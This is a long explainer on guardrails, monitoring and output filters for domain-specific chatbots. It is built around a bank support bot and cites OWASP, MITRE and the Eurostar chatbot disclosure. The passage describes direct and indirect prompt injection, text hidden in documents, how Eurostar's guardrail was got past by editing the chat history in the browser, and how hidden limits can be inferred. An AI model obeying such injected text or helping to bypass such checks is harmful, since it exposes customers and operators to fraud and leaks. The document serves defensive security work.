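# Domain-specific monitoring and output filters for chatbot security

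## What are domain-specific chatbot controls, and where do they sit?

Domain-specific chatbot controls are checks that an organisation puts around a chatbot to make it follow the rules of the organisation's field. A bank, a hospital and a railway can all build on the same language model, but the bank will want to keep out unlicensed investment advice, the hospital drug doses, and the railway offers of compensation it doesn't owe. The controls check users' messages and the chatbot's draft answers against a written policy, and can block them, edit them or pass them to a member of staff. Some controls are meant to stop attackers, while others catch mistakes the model makes without being attacked.

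Such a chatbot usually involves two organisations. The model provider trains the language model and sells access to it. The operator, such as the bank, deploys a chatbot built on that model for its own users. The provider does not know the bank's refund rules, and the bank cannot inspect the model's internals, so the operator is responsible for most of the controls described below.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

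*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide for security assessors from the American non-profit MITRE, describes a large language model as a generative model that has learned from vast amounts of text and can produce human-like text. On its own, the model continues the text it is given. The rest of what a customer would call "the chatbot" is ordinary software around the model.

Suppose a bank opens a support chatbot. Customers log in, ask about accounts, cards and loans, and can have the chatbot look up their own balance and recent transactions. The bank's policy (the written rules on what the chatbot may discuss, reveal or do) has four parts. The chatbot must keep to the bank's products and the customer's own account. It must not give investment advice. It must not promise refunds, because only staff can grant them. And it must not reveal internal limits, such as the £50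 limit on fees that front-line staff may waive without asking a manager.

Before the model produces each answer, the bank's software assembles the model's input. The system prompt, which holds the bank's standing instructions, goes first. The conversation history follows. The software resends it every time because the model retains nothing between turns. In a step called retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in the product pages and staff handbook and adds them to the input. The input also describes the available tools. A tool call is a request by the model for another program to act. The model cannot open the accounts database itself, so it can only write structured text that names the lookup tool and fills in the details, and the bank's software decides whether to run the lookup.

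The customer sees only the messages. The system prompt, retrieved passages and tool descriptions are hidden context, but any of them can appear in an answer.

### One message through the pipeline

A logged-in customer writes: "You charged me £12 on Friday. What was that for, and can I have it back?"

An input check screens the message before the model receives it. According to Help Net Security's *Before scaling GenAI, map your LLM usage and risk zones*, such a check looks for policy violations, off-topic or unauthorised queries, and prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The question about the £12 is none of these, so it goes through.

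Next, the search program retrieves the public page on card fees and, undesirably, the handbook passage about the £50 limit. An operator can put a check here too. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, part of a governance framework for AI in finance, includes queries to the document store among the traffic to monitor and filter, along with user inputs and model outputs. FINOS compares the job to that of a web firewall, which recognises addresses that exploit known flaws in a server and strips malicious code from the page that comes back. The comparison shows well where the filter sits but is less accurate about how hard filtering is, because customers' questions don't have a fixed form as web addresses do.

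The model first outputs a tool call requesting Friday's transactions. The bank's software checks that the call is well formed and concerns the logged-in customer's account, runs the lookup, and adds the result, a late-payment fee on a credit card, to the model's input. The model then runs again and drafts an answer. The draft explains the fee correctly, then tells the customer that the bank will refund it by Tuesday because it is below the £50 limit.

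An output check inspects the draft before it reaches the customer, and this draft breaks two of the bank's rules. The bank chooses how the system responds when that happens. Amazon Web Services' *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* recommends that operators define a fallback action in advance, so that the application keeps working when the model returns something undesirable. The bank's fallback might keep the explanation of the fee, cut the promise and the limit, and offer to pass the refund request to staff.

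The software keeps a log throughout. *2. Input threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, defines monitoring as observing, correlating and logging who used the model and when, what went in and out, and how the system behaved. The log is used to spot possible security incidents and reconstruct them afterwards. It may be the bank's only way to find out how often promises like the refund one occur, but it does not stop them from reaching customers.

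### How MITRE defines a guardrail

These checks are usually called guardrails, but the meaning of the term has changed. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) described guardrails as "measures within a GenAI model's structure that limit the model's output", which would put them inside the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, now places guardrails outside the model. Its July 2026 release defined them as "safety controls placed between users, tools, and generative AI models". They evaluate prompts, retrieved context, model outputs and the actions of AI agents before a program acts on them or a user sees them.

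Between these two came a wording that named the domain-specific part outright. PromptRiskDB's *Technical*, a page in a third-party database, preserves it. In that version guardrails sit between the model and the output that the user receives, and "domain specific methods" can reduce risks in areas such as these:

- etiquette and brand damage
- jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its trained refusals
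- false information
- code exploits
- SQL injections, in which text that a program passes to a database carries commands of its own
- data leakage

The risks on this list vary in severity. A rude answer embarrasses the bank, while an SQL injection can expose every account it holds, and a check that detects rudeness well may be useless against SQL injection.

MITRE's July 2026 text replaces the phrase and the list with a longer catalogue of implementations, much of which covers the same material stage by stage. Input controls screen for off-topic requests and injection attempts, retrieval controls filter documents from untrusted sources, and tool controls validate each call and its arguments before anything runs. Output controls scan for personal data, secrets, unsupported claims and unsafe code. Some of these controls are plain rules, such as blocklists and patterns that match the format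 of a card number. Others use a guard model, which is a language model or classifier used only to judge messages against a policy. MITRE also wants operators to log their guardrails' decisions and use observed failures to update the policies and test sets. Kressel and colleagues address the same concern with interview questions for assessors, who are to ask how an organisation updates and reviews its prompt filters to prevent bypasses.

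### What a guardrail is not

Three other things limit what a chatbot does, and people often call all of them guardrails. They differ in who controls them and what happens when they fail.

Providers train models to decline certain requests, a process that MITRE lists separately as alignment. These refusals are part of the model, so every operator that uses it benefits from them, but no provider has trained a model to keep this bank's £50 threshold secret. The bank could train the model further on its own rules, which is called fine-tuning, but MITRE warns that this can remove safety behaviour the model has already learned.

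The operator controls the instructions in the system prompt and can write them with little effort. MITRE calls them guidelines, and its examples include telling the model to stay within the approved domain, to refuse requests outside it, and to treat retrieved text as untrusted data. The bank's system prompt can state all four rules in a paragraph. But the model receives the rule against mentioning internal limits as text, in the same input as the customer's message and the handbook passage, and nothing forces the model to give that rule precedence. In the example, the model broke the rule even though it was in the prompt. MITRE advises that guidelines are most effective when operators pair them with guardrails that validate inputs, outputs, retrieved context and tool use.

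Access control sits in the surrounding software and does not depend on language. Oracle, which sells both kinds of product, says in its guidance on AI security that a traditional control authenticates an identity, evaluates a policy, and allows or denies the action, while a guardrail adds a layer of detection around what enters and leaves the AI system. Detection can be wrong, so an output check that searches answers for other people's balances will sometimes miss one. But if the account lookup accepts only the logged-in customer's account number, no wording can make it return a neighbour's balance. MITRE's rule for such cases is that an agent acting for a user should hold no permission that the user lacks. This applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task requires.

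Sources draw the line between guardrails and access control differently. MITRE counts permission checks as a type of rule-based guardrail, so the test on the account number would qualify under its definition. Keeping the two separate is still useful, because an operator who has bought a filter may believe that it solves the access problem. Help Net Security calls guardrails a last line of defence that does not replace access control. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* likewise tells designers to decide where authentication and authorisation happen, and treats guardrails as an additional measure. The catalogue entry in Mondoo's *CWE 1426* classes the failure to validate a model's output as a software weakness. It recommends both external moderators and running the output in a space without privileges, because nobody can trust that output.

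According to IBM's 2025 data breach report, cited in the company's *What are AI guardrails?*, 97% of AI-related breaches occurred in environments without access controls. IBM uses this figure to argue for guardrails, but it concerns access controls. IBM also doesn't give the equivalent figure for AI systems that suffered no breach. If most of those lacked access controls too, the 97% would be little evidence of how much the controls protect.

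The bank can instruct the model not to disclose the £50 limit in the staff handbook, check outputs for internal limits, or remove the handbook from the collection that the customer chatbot searches. Removal is the most reliable of the three because it leaves the model with no limit to reveal, but it is possible only because customers do not need the handbook. They do need their own transactions, so the bank cannot remove those and has to rely on checks to protect them.

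### Why a general harm filter misses the bank's rules

Many filters on the market look for broad categories of harmful content, such as hate, violence or sexual material. The draft about the £12 fee contains none of these. It is polite and helpful, and would be a very good answer at an online shop whose chatbot may grant small refunds. But it breaks a rule that exists only at this bank, and a filter that hasn't been given that rule cannot detect the violation. Help Net Security gives the similar example of a chatbot for onboarding new employees, which should not answer questions about salary bands, even though a chatbot for the payroll department may.

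General filters can also block legitimate requests. For example, a bank customer might write that a former partner has threatened to kill her and knows her card PIN. A general filter may well stop her message because of its violent language, even though she is asking for help that the bank's support desk exists to give.

IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, published by an association of privacy professionals, argues that because guardrails have to run on every use of a system, they tend to rely on cheap, fast methods such as word filtering and miss contextual, subtle or domain-specific risks, especially legal ones. The description of the methods fits some products better than others, since MITRE's catalogue includes dedicated reviewer models. The criticism about missed risks is harder to answer. Writing the bank's rules into a check tells it what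 to look for, but lawyers disagree about whether a sentence amounts to investment advice, and a guard model has to decide in the time a customer will wait for a reply.

### How to measure a check

Any check will miss some violations and flag some harmless messages. Four measures describe how often these errors occur. In an invented example, the bank's output check screens 10,000 draft answers, of which 100 actually break the policy.

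| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless answer | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the check catches: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real violations: 90 of 288, or about 31%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

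F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With these counts, F1 is about 0.46. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a check cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

When violations are rare, more than two thirds of the alarms from a check with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate can be false. On a test set of 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless answers, the same check flags 900 violations and 20 harmless answers, which gives it a precision of about 98% and an F1 of 0.94. Developers often test on balanced sets like this, so a published precision or F1 means little unless the reader knows the share of violations in the test set. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on that share, but they do change when the messages are harder or easier to judge.

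Small false-positive rates also add up over a conversation. If the bank checks ten harmless answers, each with a 2% chance of being flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets flagged is about 18%. Many guard models return a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the check acts. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless answers but lets more violations through. F1 doesn't help with this choice because it weighs precision and recall equally, while a bank may reasonably consider one leaked account worse than a hundred harmless answers blocked by mistake.

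## Which security breaches are they meant to stop?

Counting the violations a check catches requires a definition of a violation. For security, a common starting point is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks in software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents.

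A security breach, in the ordinary sense, means somebody has obtained information or caused an action that they had no right to. Six classes of breach matter for a chatbot like the bank's. They overlap because an attack can begin in one class and do its damage in another, so the best place for a check may not be where the attack began.

### Disclosure of personal or confidential data

OWASP calls this type of breach sensitive information disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises it as a system exposing confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The harm falls on the people or the business that the data describes.

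This can happen without an attacker. For example, an employee of the bank might save a complaint letter in the same folder as the product pages, and the search program indexes the whole folder. When a customer asks how to dispute a late fee, the letter closely matches the question, so the search program adds it to the model's input, and the answer includes another customer's name and account number. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, published by HackerDNA, a company that trains security testers, describes most real leaks in roughly this way. Retrieval works as designed, but the collection contains a document that should never have been there. HackerDNA gives no count to support "most".

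The bank could stop this leak at retrieval, by dropping any document that the logged-in customer has no permission to read, or at output, by searching the draft for names, addresses and account numbers. The output check is weaker because it depends on recognising the data. It can find an account number by its fixed format, but it could miss an anecdote about a customer in Leeds who fell behind on payments after her divorce, even though her neighbours might recognise her from it.

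The model can also leak its training data. HackerDNA describes an attack, cited by OWASP, that made OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo reproduce more than 10,000 unique pieces of its training data in November 2023 for about $200 in usage fees. The bank faces this risk if it fine-tunes a model on real customer letters, because it cannot then remove a letter from the model.

A chatbot can leak data through channels other than the answer on the screen. Respan lists others that the 2026 edition counts as disclosure channels, including the details a model fills in when it calls a tool, its written reasoning, logs, and response times. OWASP wants operators to apply the same redaction rules to all of them. That includes the log the bank keeps to detect leaks, which is itself a large store of account details.

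Response times are a harder problem. HackerDNA explains that when several organisations share one document store, the search program often looks through everything before the software applies access rules. The number of results and the time they take then depend partly on documents that the user isn't allowed to open. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, says that attackers may be able to use this to infer information about other customers' documents, even when authentication works. An output check cannot prevent this, because the answer contains nothing forbidden. The search program has to apply the permissions before it searches.

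### Exposure of hidden context

OWASP's 2025 list had an entry called system prompt leakage. The 2026 edition renames it hidden context exposure and extends it to developer instructions, retrieved policy text, tool descriptions and workflow rules.

The bank's £50 limit shows why the old name was too narrow. The model got the limit from the staff handbook, so a team that tested only whether the chatbot would recite its system prompt would have found nothing wrong. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's account that quotes the OWASP document at length, adds that the old name made the problem sound contained, as if an attacker could learn only the chatbot's instructions.

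Under the new entry, exposure matters mainly because it makes other attacks more effective. A customer who knows about the £50 limit can keep every claim just below it. An attacker who has read the description of the account lookup tool knows what it accepts and can target it more precisely. If the bank had put a database password in the system prompt, leaking the prompt would expose the database too. According to Invicti, OWASP therefore grades the severity of an exposure from informational to critical.

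An output check can compare each draft with the hidden text and block long matching passages. This stops a customer from getting the chatbot to recite the handbook. But SecureFlag notes in its summary of the entry that attackers can also infer or reconstruct hidden context. If the chatbot says a £51 fee needs a manager's approval but doesn't say this about a £49 fee, a patient customer can work out the limit without seeing the sentence that contains it.

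OWASP advises operators to assume that attackers will discover hidden context. According to SC Media, operators should keep passwords and access tokens out of it and never rely on it alone to enforce permissions. An operator that follows this advice can tolerate an output check that misses some leaks, because the leaked context is of little use to attackers.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

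Prompt injection is a method of attack that can cause disclosure and most of the other harms described here. In direct injection, the attacker types the manipulative text into the chat. In indirect injection, the attacker places it in something else that the model will read, such as a web page, a document or the result of a tool call. OWASP (2023) drew this distinction in its first list, where direct injections overwrite the system prompt and indirect ones manipulate inputs from external sources.

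The definition has since broadened. In 2023 OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, according to SC Media. The 2026 definition covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the input can come from a legitimate user, so the definition includes an honest customer who confuses the chatbot by accident. The input also does not have to be readable by people, since attackers can hide instructions in an image or an audio file. Such a broad definition makes injections hard to count, because two organisations with identical traffic could report very different numbers.

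In a direct injection at the bank, a customer might claim to be a branch manager and tell the chatbot to approve her refund. If the model complies, she gets a written promise of a refund. She doesn't get anyone else's data, because the account lookup accepts only her own account number. An input check has a fair chance of stopping her, since it reads the message containing the attempt.

Indirect injection usually has a different victim. Suppose the bank lets customers upload documents, and a customer photographs a letter supposedly from the bank and asks whether it is genuine. The fraudster who sent the letter has added an instruction for the model in print too faint for her to notice. If the model follows it, the chatbot confirms that the letter is genuine and repeats the fraudster's phone number as the bank's. An input check that covers only her typed words will pass the question because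 it is innocent.

Fraudsters already hide text from human readers. *OWASP LLM top 10*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that in April 2026 the security research group Forcepoint X-Labs catalogued ten indirect injections it had found in circulation, including white text on a white background in PDF files. A check on uploads therefore has to examine the text the model will receive, which may differ from what a person sees on the page.

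The bank can also interrupt this attack by checking the chatbot's output. A rule can compare every phone number in a draft reply with the bank's published numbers and remove any that do not match. This works however the fraudster phrased the hidden line, and even if the model invented the number. The rule covers only phone numbers, so the bank would need further rules for web addresses, payment account numbers, and the verdict on the letter.

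Some injections last longer than one conversation. Invicti points out that if an attacker's text gets into the bank's document collection, or into the chatbot's notes about a customer, it can affect every later conversation that draws on them. Blocking one bad answer does not remove that text. Operators cannot yet prevent injection entirely, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

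In 2025, a demonstrated attack made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak secrets through formatted text that the software displayed. Microsoft fixed the flaw that May. Wiz calls the attack the first confirmed indirect injection against a product in use that required no action by the victim. An input check on the user's messages would have missed it because those messages contained nothing suspicious.

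### Output that a browser, database or terminal executes

The Copilot attack also depended on a weakness outside the model. The display software applied the formatting in the model's output when it should have treated the output as untrusted text. OWASP calls this type of weakness improper output handling, meaning that a system passes model output to another component without enough validation.

If the bank's website inserts the chatbot's answer into the page unchanged and the answer contains a script, the browser runs the script inside the customer's logged-in session. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting. The script could come from an injected instruction or from a retrieved document that the model quoted exactly. Even without a script, a page that automatically loads images linked in an answer can leak data, because the request for an image can carry information to whoever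 owns the address.

Databases raise the same problem when a model writes its own queries. The bank avoids most of it because its model only fills in the details of a fixed lookup. Terminals, the text windows in which engineers run commands, are a less obvious risk. Certain invisible characters make a terminal perform an action instead of displaying a letter. An answer that looked harmless in the customer's chat could therefore cause trouble days later, when an engineer at the bank opens the log in a terminal. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition added terminals and automatic image loading to this entry.

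Plain rules suit this class better than a guard model. The bank's software can convert scripts into text that the browser displays rather than runs, refuse images and links outside the bank's own sites, and strip control characters before it writes to the log. None of these rules requires judging what the customer meant. A guard model that checks tone and topic might well pass the dangerous answer, because it can look to a human reader like an ordinary explanation of a card fee.

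### Tool calls beyond the task

When a chatbot can take actions, manipulating it can lead to harmful actions as well as bad answers. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused that output. Respan lists the root causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

The bank might add a tool for freezing lost cards. The tool's functionality is excessive if it can also order a replacement card to a new address, which freezing a card doesn't require. Permissions are excessive if the transaction lookup, which only reads records, connects to the database under an identity that can also change and delete them. Autonomy is excessive if the software orders a card without asking the customer to confirm. The hidden line in the fraudster's letter could then make the model request a replacement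 card for an address the fraudster chose, rather than only supply a false phone number.

A filter that judges language is a poor defence at this point because the request for a card is polite, well formed and on topic, and many customers make the same request honestly. To tell fraudulent requests from honest ones, a check needs facts from outside the conversation, such as whether the address matches the one on file and whether the customer confirmed the order in the bank's app. According to Respan's summary, OWASP recommends routing privileged calls through fixed rules in ordinary software, which revalidate the intent and the details when the call runs.

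Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees that giving an AI system less agency makes it more secure. He told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that a system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own flaws, so restricting it makes it both less capable and less secure. That argument may hold for a system that maintains software, but it is weak for a card-support chatbot, which has no reason to repair anything and can do its whole job with a few narrow tools.

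### Help with attacks on somebody else

In this class the victim may have no connection with the operator. While the bank's systems work normally, a person could ask its chatbot to write code for breaking into a company's network, or to draft a message in the bank's style that asks people to confirm their card details.

According to Claw Times, attackers began using Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, and related tools in late December 2025 to automate reconnaissance and exploit development against Mexican government agencies. The article summarises OWASP's report on eight incidents from January to 11 April 2026. The Top 10, which covers the security of the application itself, has no separate entry for this kind of misuse.

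A bank's domain limits give some protection here as a side effect. A check that keeps the chatbot to the bank's products will block the request for attack code without having to identify it as an attack. The fraudulent message is harder to catch because cards and account security are on topic. The bank needs a specific rule for it, such as one against drafting messages that claim to come from the bank. For other misuse, the bank relies on the model provider's safeguards.

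### When a false, rude or off-topic answer becomes a security matter

If the chatbot insults a customer or writes her a poem about trains, the bank has a complaint or a small bill, but nobody has gained access to anything. The bank may still want to check for such answers, but counting them together with leaked accounts would make its security figures meaningless.

Whether a false answer is a security breach can depend on who or what acts on it. The unauthorised promise of a £12 refund is a policy violation and perhaps a legal nuisance. If the bank later connects a program that automatically pays any refund the chatbot mentions, the same promise would send money to the customer. OWASP's entry on misinformation uses a similar test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, it covers answers that are wrong or poorly supported but convincing enough for a person or a program to act on.

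Coding assistants, for example, sometimes invent plausible names for software packages that do not exist, which lets attackers reach developers without attacking the assistant itself. HackerDNA reports that attackers register these names in advance and fill the packages with malicious code, so that a developer who trusts the suggestion installs it.

OWASP distinguishes wrong output from improper output handling, in which another component uses the output unsafely. The two faults need different checks. Comparing the refund promise with the bank's refund records would expose it, but cleaning up its formatting would not. If an answer is correct but contains a script, checking its facts will not catch the problem, so the output has to be cleaned before another component uses it.

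Someone who sends the chatbot thousands of long off-topic requests, such as puzzles, can also run up a large bill or slow the service for everyone else. OWASP calls this unbounded consumption and recommends quotas and spending limits, which apply regardless of what the messages say.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

Most of these classes correspond to an entry on the 2026 list, but the list's order is little help in deciding which ones a particular operator should deal with first.

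| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

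Message checks mostly can't stop supply chain attacks or poisoning, because the attacker corrupts the model, its data or its software before a customer's conversation begins. Vector and embedding weaknesses are in the search technology behind retrieval, including the shared document stores described earlier. Improper output handling fell furthest in the ranking, but Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that it was still unsafe and that the entries above it had become more urgent.

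Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, but about 14% lacked enough detail, leaving 6,639. The final ranking gives three quarters of the weight to the vote and one quarter to the incidents. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they did not want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. The incident data can move an entry up or down by a tier where it differs widely from the vote, but it cannot change the list as a whole.

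The votes and the incident record agree on some entries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' concern about data disclosure closely matches the incident record. In the announcement that OWASP (2026) published in September, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, claims that the agreement is clearest for excessive agency. The gap is widest for misinformation, which rose only from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident record but near the bottom in the vote.

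Prompt injection, by contrast, ranks first in OWASP's top ten, but on incident counts alone it would not make the list. According to OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, teams fight injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

Defences may well have lowered the count, but it would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if they often succeeded and nobody recorded it. Poor recording is a serious possibility. In a 2024 interview that Malware News reposted, Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 project, said that descriptions in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, were not well suited to recording the risks of language models. Whereas a database either is or isn't open to SQL injection, an injection against a model may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Companies also limit what outsiders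 can report. HackerDNA says that many programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws still exclude model behaviour, or accept prompt injection only when the researcher can show an effect on a connected system.

Sorting incidents into classes could lower the count of injections further. The Copilot attack began as an indirect injection, used unsafe display of output, and ended in disclosure of secrets. A classifier that assigns each incident to one class may well label this one disclosure, since victims notice and describe that part. The attack would then be counted as a disclosure and not as an injection, although it involved both.

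Data disclosure does not fit OWASP's explanation well. Practitioners rank it second and presumably spend heavily on preventing it, yet many incidents are on record. A reasonable reply is that many disclosures need no attacker, so defences aimed at attackers would not reduce them. If so, effort alone does not predict a low count.

Wilson's more recent remarks also make the simple form of the explanation harder to accept. He told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Defences could still be keeping incidents rare if they work mainly by limiting what a model can reach after an injection succeeds. In that case, many injections succeed but do too little damage for anyone to report, and the rarity of incidents doesn't show that input checks stop them.

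On this evidence, poor recording and sorting explain the low count at least as well as successful defence does, so the count is a weak guide to how dangerous injection is. Better evidence would count separately the attempts, those that changed the model's behaviour, and those that caused harm. Public databases collect mostly the last of these. Operators could collect more by following OWASP's guidance on monitoring, which recommends recording whether the policy permitted or denied each action an agent attempted, in storage the agent cannot modify. At the bank, that record would include a denied request to send a card to an unknown address, which no public database would list because no customer lost anything.

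## How does a system watch a conversation as it happens?

A denied request for a replacement card might be a fraudster's first attempt or an honest customer's mistake. The bank often needs the rest of the conversation to tell which, so it matters what its monitoring software reads and when.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor uses the least computing power when it reads only the customer's latest message. Such a monitor can catch someone who claims to be a branch manager and demands a refund, but a question such as "And what about £45?" looks harmless without the messages before it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this problem conversational risk accumulation, where the conversation as a whole breaks the policy but every message in it scores below the alarm threshold. A user might split a forbidden request into innocent parts,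 or rephrase it until the model stops refusing. A user can also move gradually from a permitted topic to a forbidden one, collect minor facts that together identify a person, or plant a false instruction early on that later answers rely on.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation has a chance of catching these, but it still misses text that never appears in the chat window. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on tampering with conversation histories, names three places where an attacker may be able to write: the stored history, the current prompt, and the content that the software adds from documents and tools. At the bank, the choice of scope would work out like this:

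| The monitor reads | It can catch | It misses |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message | A customer posing as a manager | Questions that reveal the £50 limit only in combination |
| Whole conversation | That series of questions | A hidden instruction in an uploaded letter |
| Retrieved text and uploads | The hidden instruction | Mistakes the model makes with clean documents |
| Tool calls and their results | A card order to an unknown address | A false promise, which needs no tool |
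| Draft answer | The refund promise | An action that a tool has already carried out |

The bank can combine all five, but each one it adds makes the check slower and exposes more personal data to it.

### Eurostar's chatbot

Reading the whole conversation helps only if the monitor checks the same conversation that the model receives. In 2025, this was not true of the public website chatbot run by Eurostar, the Channel Tunnel passenger train company. Ross Donald, head of penetration testing at the British security firm Pen Test Partners, examined the chatbot under Eurostar's published scheme for reporting flaws. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his account at length.

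Each time a customer sent a message, the browser sent the entire conversation to Eurostar's server, but the server checked only the latest message. Anyone could edit the earlier messages in their own browser, and the server would pass them to the model as trusted context. Donald used this gap to get past the guardrail and got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

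Donald found two further flaws. The chat window displayed HTML, the code that web pages are made of, exactly as the model produced it, so an attacker could have inserted a script or a phishing link into what looked like a Eurostar answer. The server also accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages. He thought an attacker could combine these flaws to plant code in another customer's chat, but he did not test this.

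Nobody has shown that the flaws harmed a customer. In City AM's report *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Donald agreed that his injection exposed no other user's data. Writing as mldangelo in *eurostar chatbot analysis*, a developer at Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argued that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities because Donald hadn't gained unauthorized access or shown any harm. The developer added that getting past the guardrail of a help chatbot that has no tools only produces different text, and that some model providers publish their system prompts anyway. The developer did accept that the HTML flaw was a real, low-severity bug and agreed that the server should enforce its own decisions.

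That seems a fair judgement of how serious the flaws were at Eurostar, but it is less reassuring about the guardrail, which approved conversations it had mostly not examined. The same design would have been a serious failure at a bank whose chatbot can order cards, and the operator would have seen nothing wrong in its records of passed checks.

Eurostar and the researchers also argued over the report itself. According to City AM, Pen Test Partners emailed its findings on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but received no answer. After nearly a month, Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn and asked him to confirm that the report had arrived. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* gives the reply in Dutch, saying that some people see this as blackmail. Donald objected that blackmail requires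 a threat and that his firm had made none.

Eurostar had meanwhile moved its reporting scheme to a new page and had no record of the original email. It later acknowledged overlooking the message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). The company told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing in December, but the same article quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

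Other websites have the same weakness. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of ready-made chatbot plugins, found eight, used by about 8,000 websites, that accept the conversation history from the browser without verifying it. Seven of the eight also accepted forged messages in the system role, which the model treats as extra instructions from the operator. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, forged histories made injections three to eight times as successful.

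The server can fix this by verifying the history it checks. The bank can keep the conversation on its own server and use the browser's copy only for display. Or it can attach a cryptographic signature to every message and verify all the signatures each time. A signature is a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. Either way, the check and the model should receive identical text.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* states that verification can prove what the system stored, but not that the stored content is true. If a customer falsely writes that a manager has approved her refund, an authentic history will include that false claim.

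### Before, during or after the answer

A system can check a conversation while the customer waits, or check the log later. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, says a guard model delays each request by 100 to 500 milliseconds, and prefers fixed patterns that decide in less than a millisecond.

The half-second check adds less delay than giving up streaming, the practice of displaying an answer word by word as the model produces it. If the bank's model needs eight seconds for a full answer and the check needs another half second, a customer who could have started reading almost at once waits eight and a half seconds. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to display the words immediately and withdraw the answer if it fails the check. By then the customer may have read or copied the harmful part.

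Li and colleagues built a monitor that scores each token (a word or part of a word) as the answer streams, using the user's prompt and everything the model has written so far. When the number of suspicious tokens reaches a limit set by the operator, the software stops the answer. In their tests, the monitor reached an F1 above 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, after reading an average of 18% of an answer.

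Stopping that early may be less impressive than it sounds. The team created training data by labelling every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, which could teach a monitor to react to a topic's vocabulary. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents a rival method, compared where several monitors stopped with where human annotators first marked unsafe text in 300 answers. The monitor by Li and colleagues and a streaming version of the guard model Qwen3Guard tended to stop before any unsafe text had appeared. Stopping too soon did not lower their F1 scores, because those answers did turn unsafe later. *FreoStream* (2026), which also presents a rival method, reports that streaming monitors often block sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable against jailbreaks.

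Reacting to vocabulary would be a serious fault in a filter for the bank's rules, because "I can't promise you a refund" and "I promise you a refund" share most of their words but only the second breaks the policy. A more suitable compromise is to release the answer one sentence at a time. While the customer reads the explanation of the £12 fee, the software checks the next sentence and blocks the promise before it appears. This method also keeps an account number in one piece, whereas a check on each fragment might miss it because no fragment contains all the digits. It works less well for investment advice, which can emerge from several sentences that are each acceptable.

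Checking the log afterwards adds no delay for the customer, and it lets the bank use slower, better models and compare thousands of conversations. However, it finds violations only after they have happened, when some can no longer be corrected. The bank can write to a customer the next morning about a false refund promise, but it cannot take back an account number that a stranger has read. It should therefore check tool calls and personal data before anything leaves the system, and can leave tone and long-term trends to the nightly review.

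### Adding up a conversation

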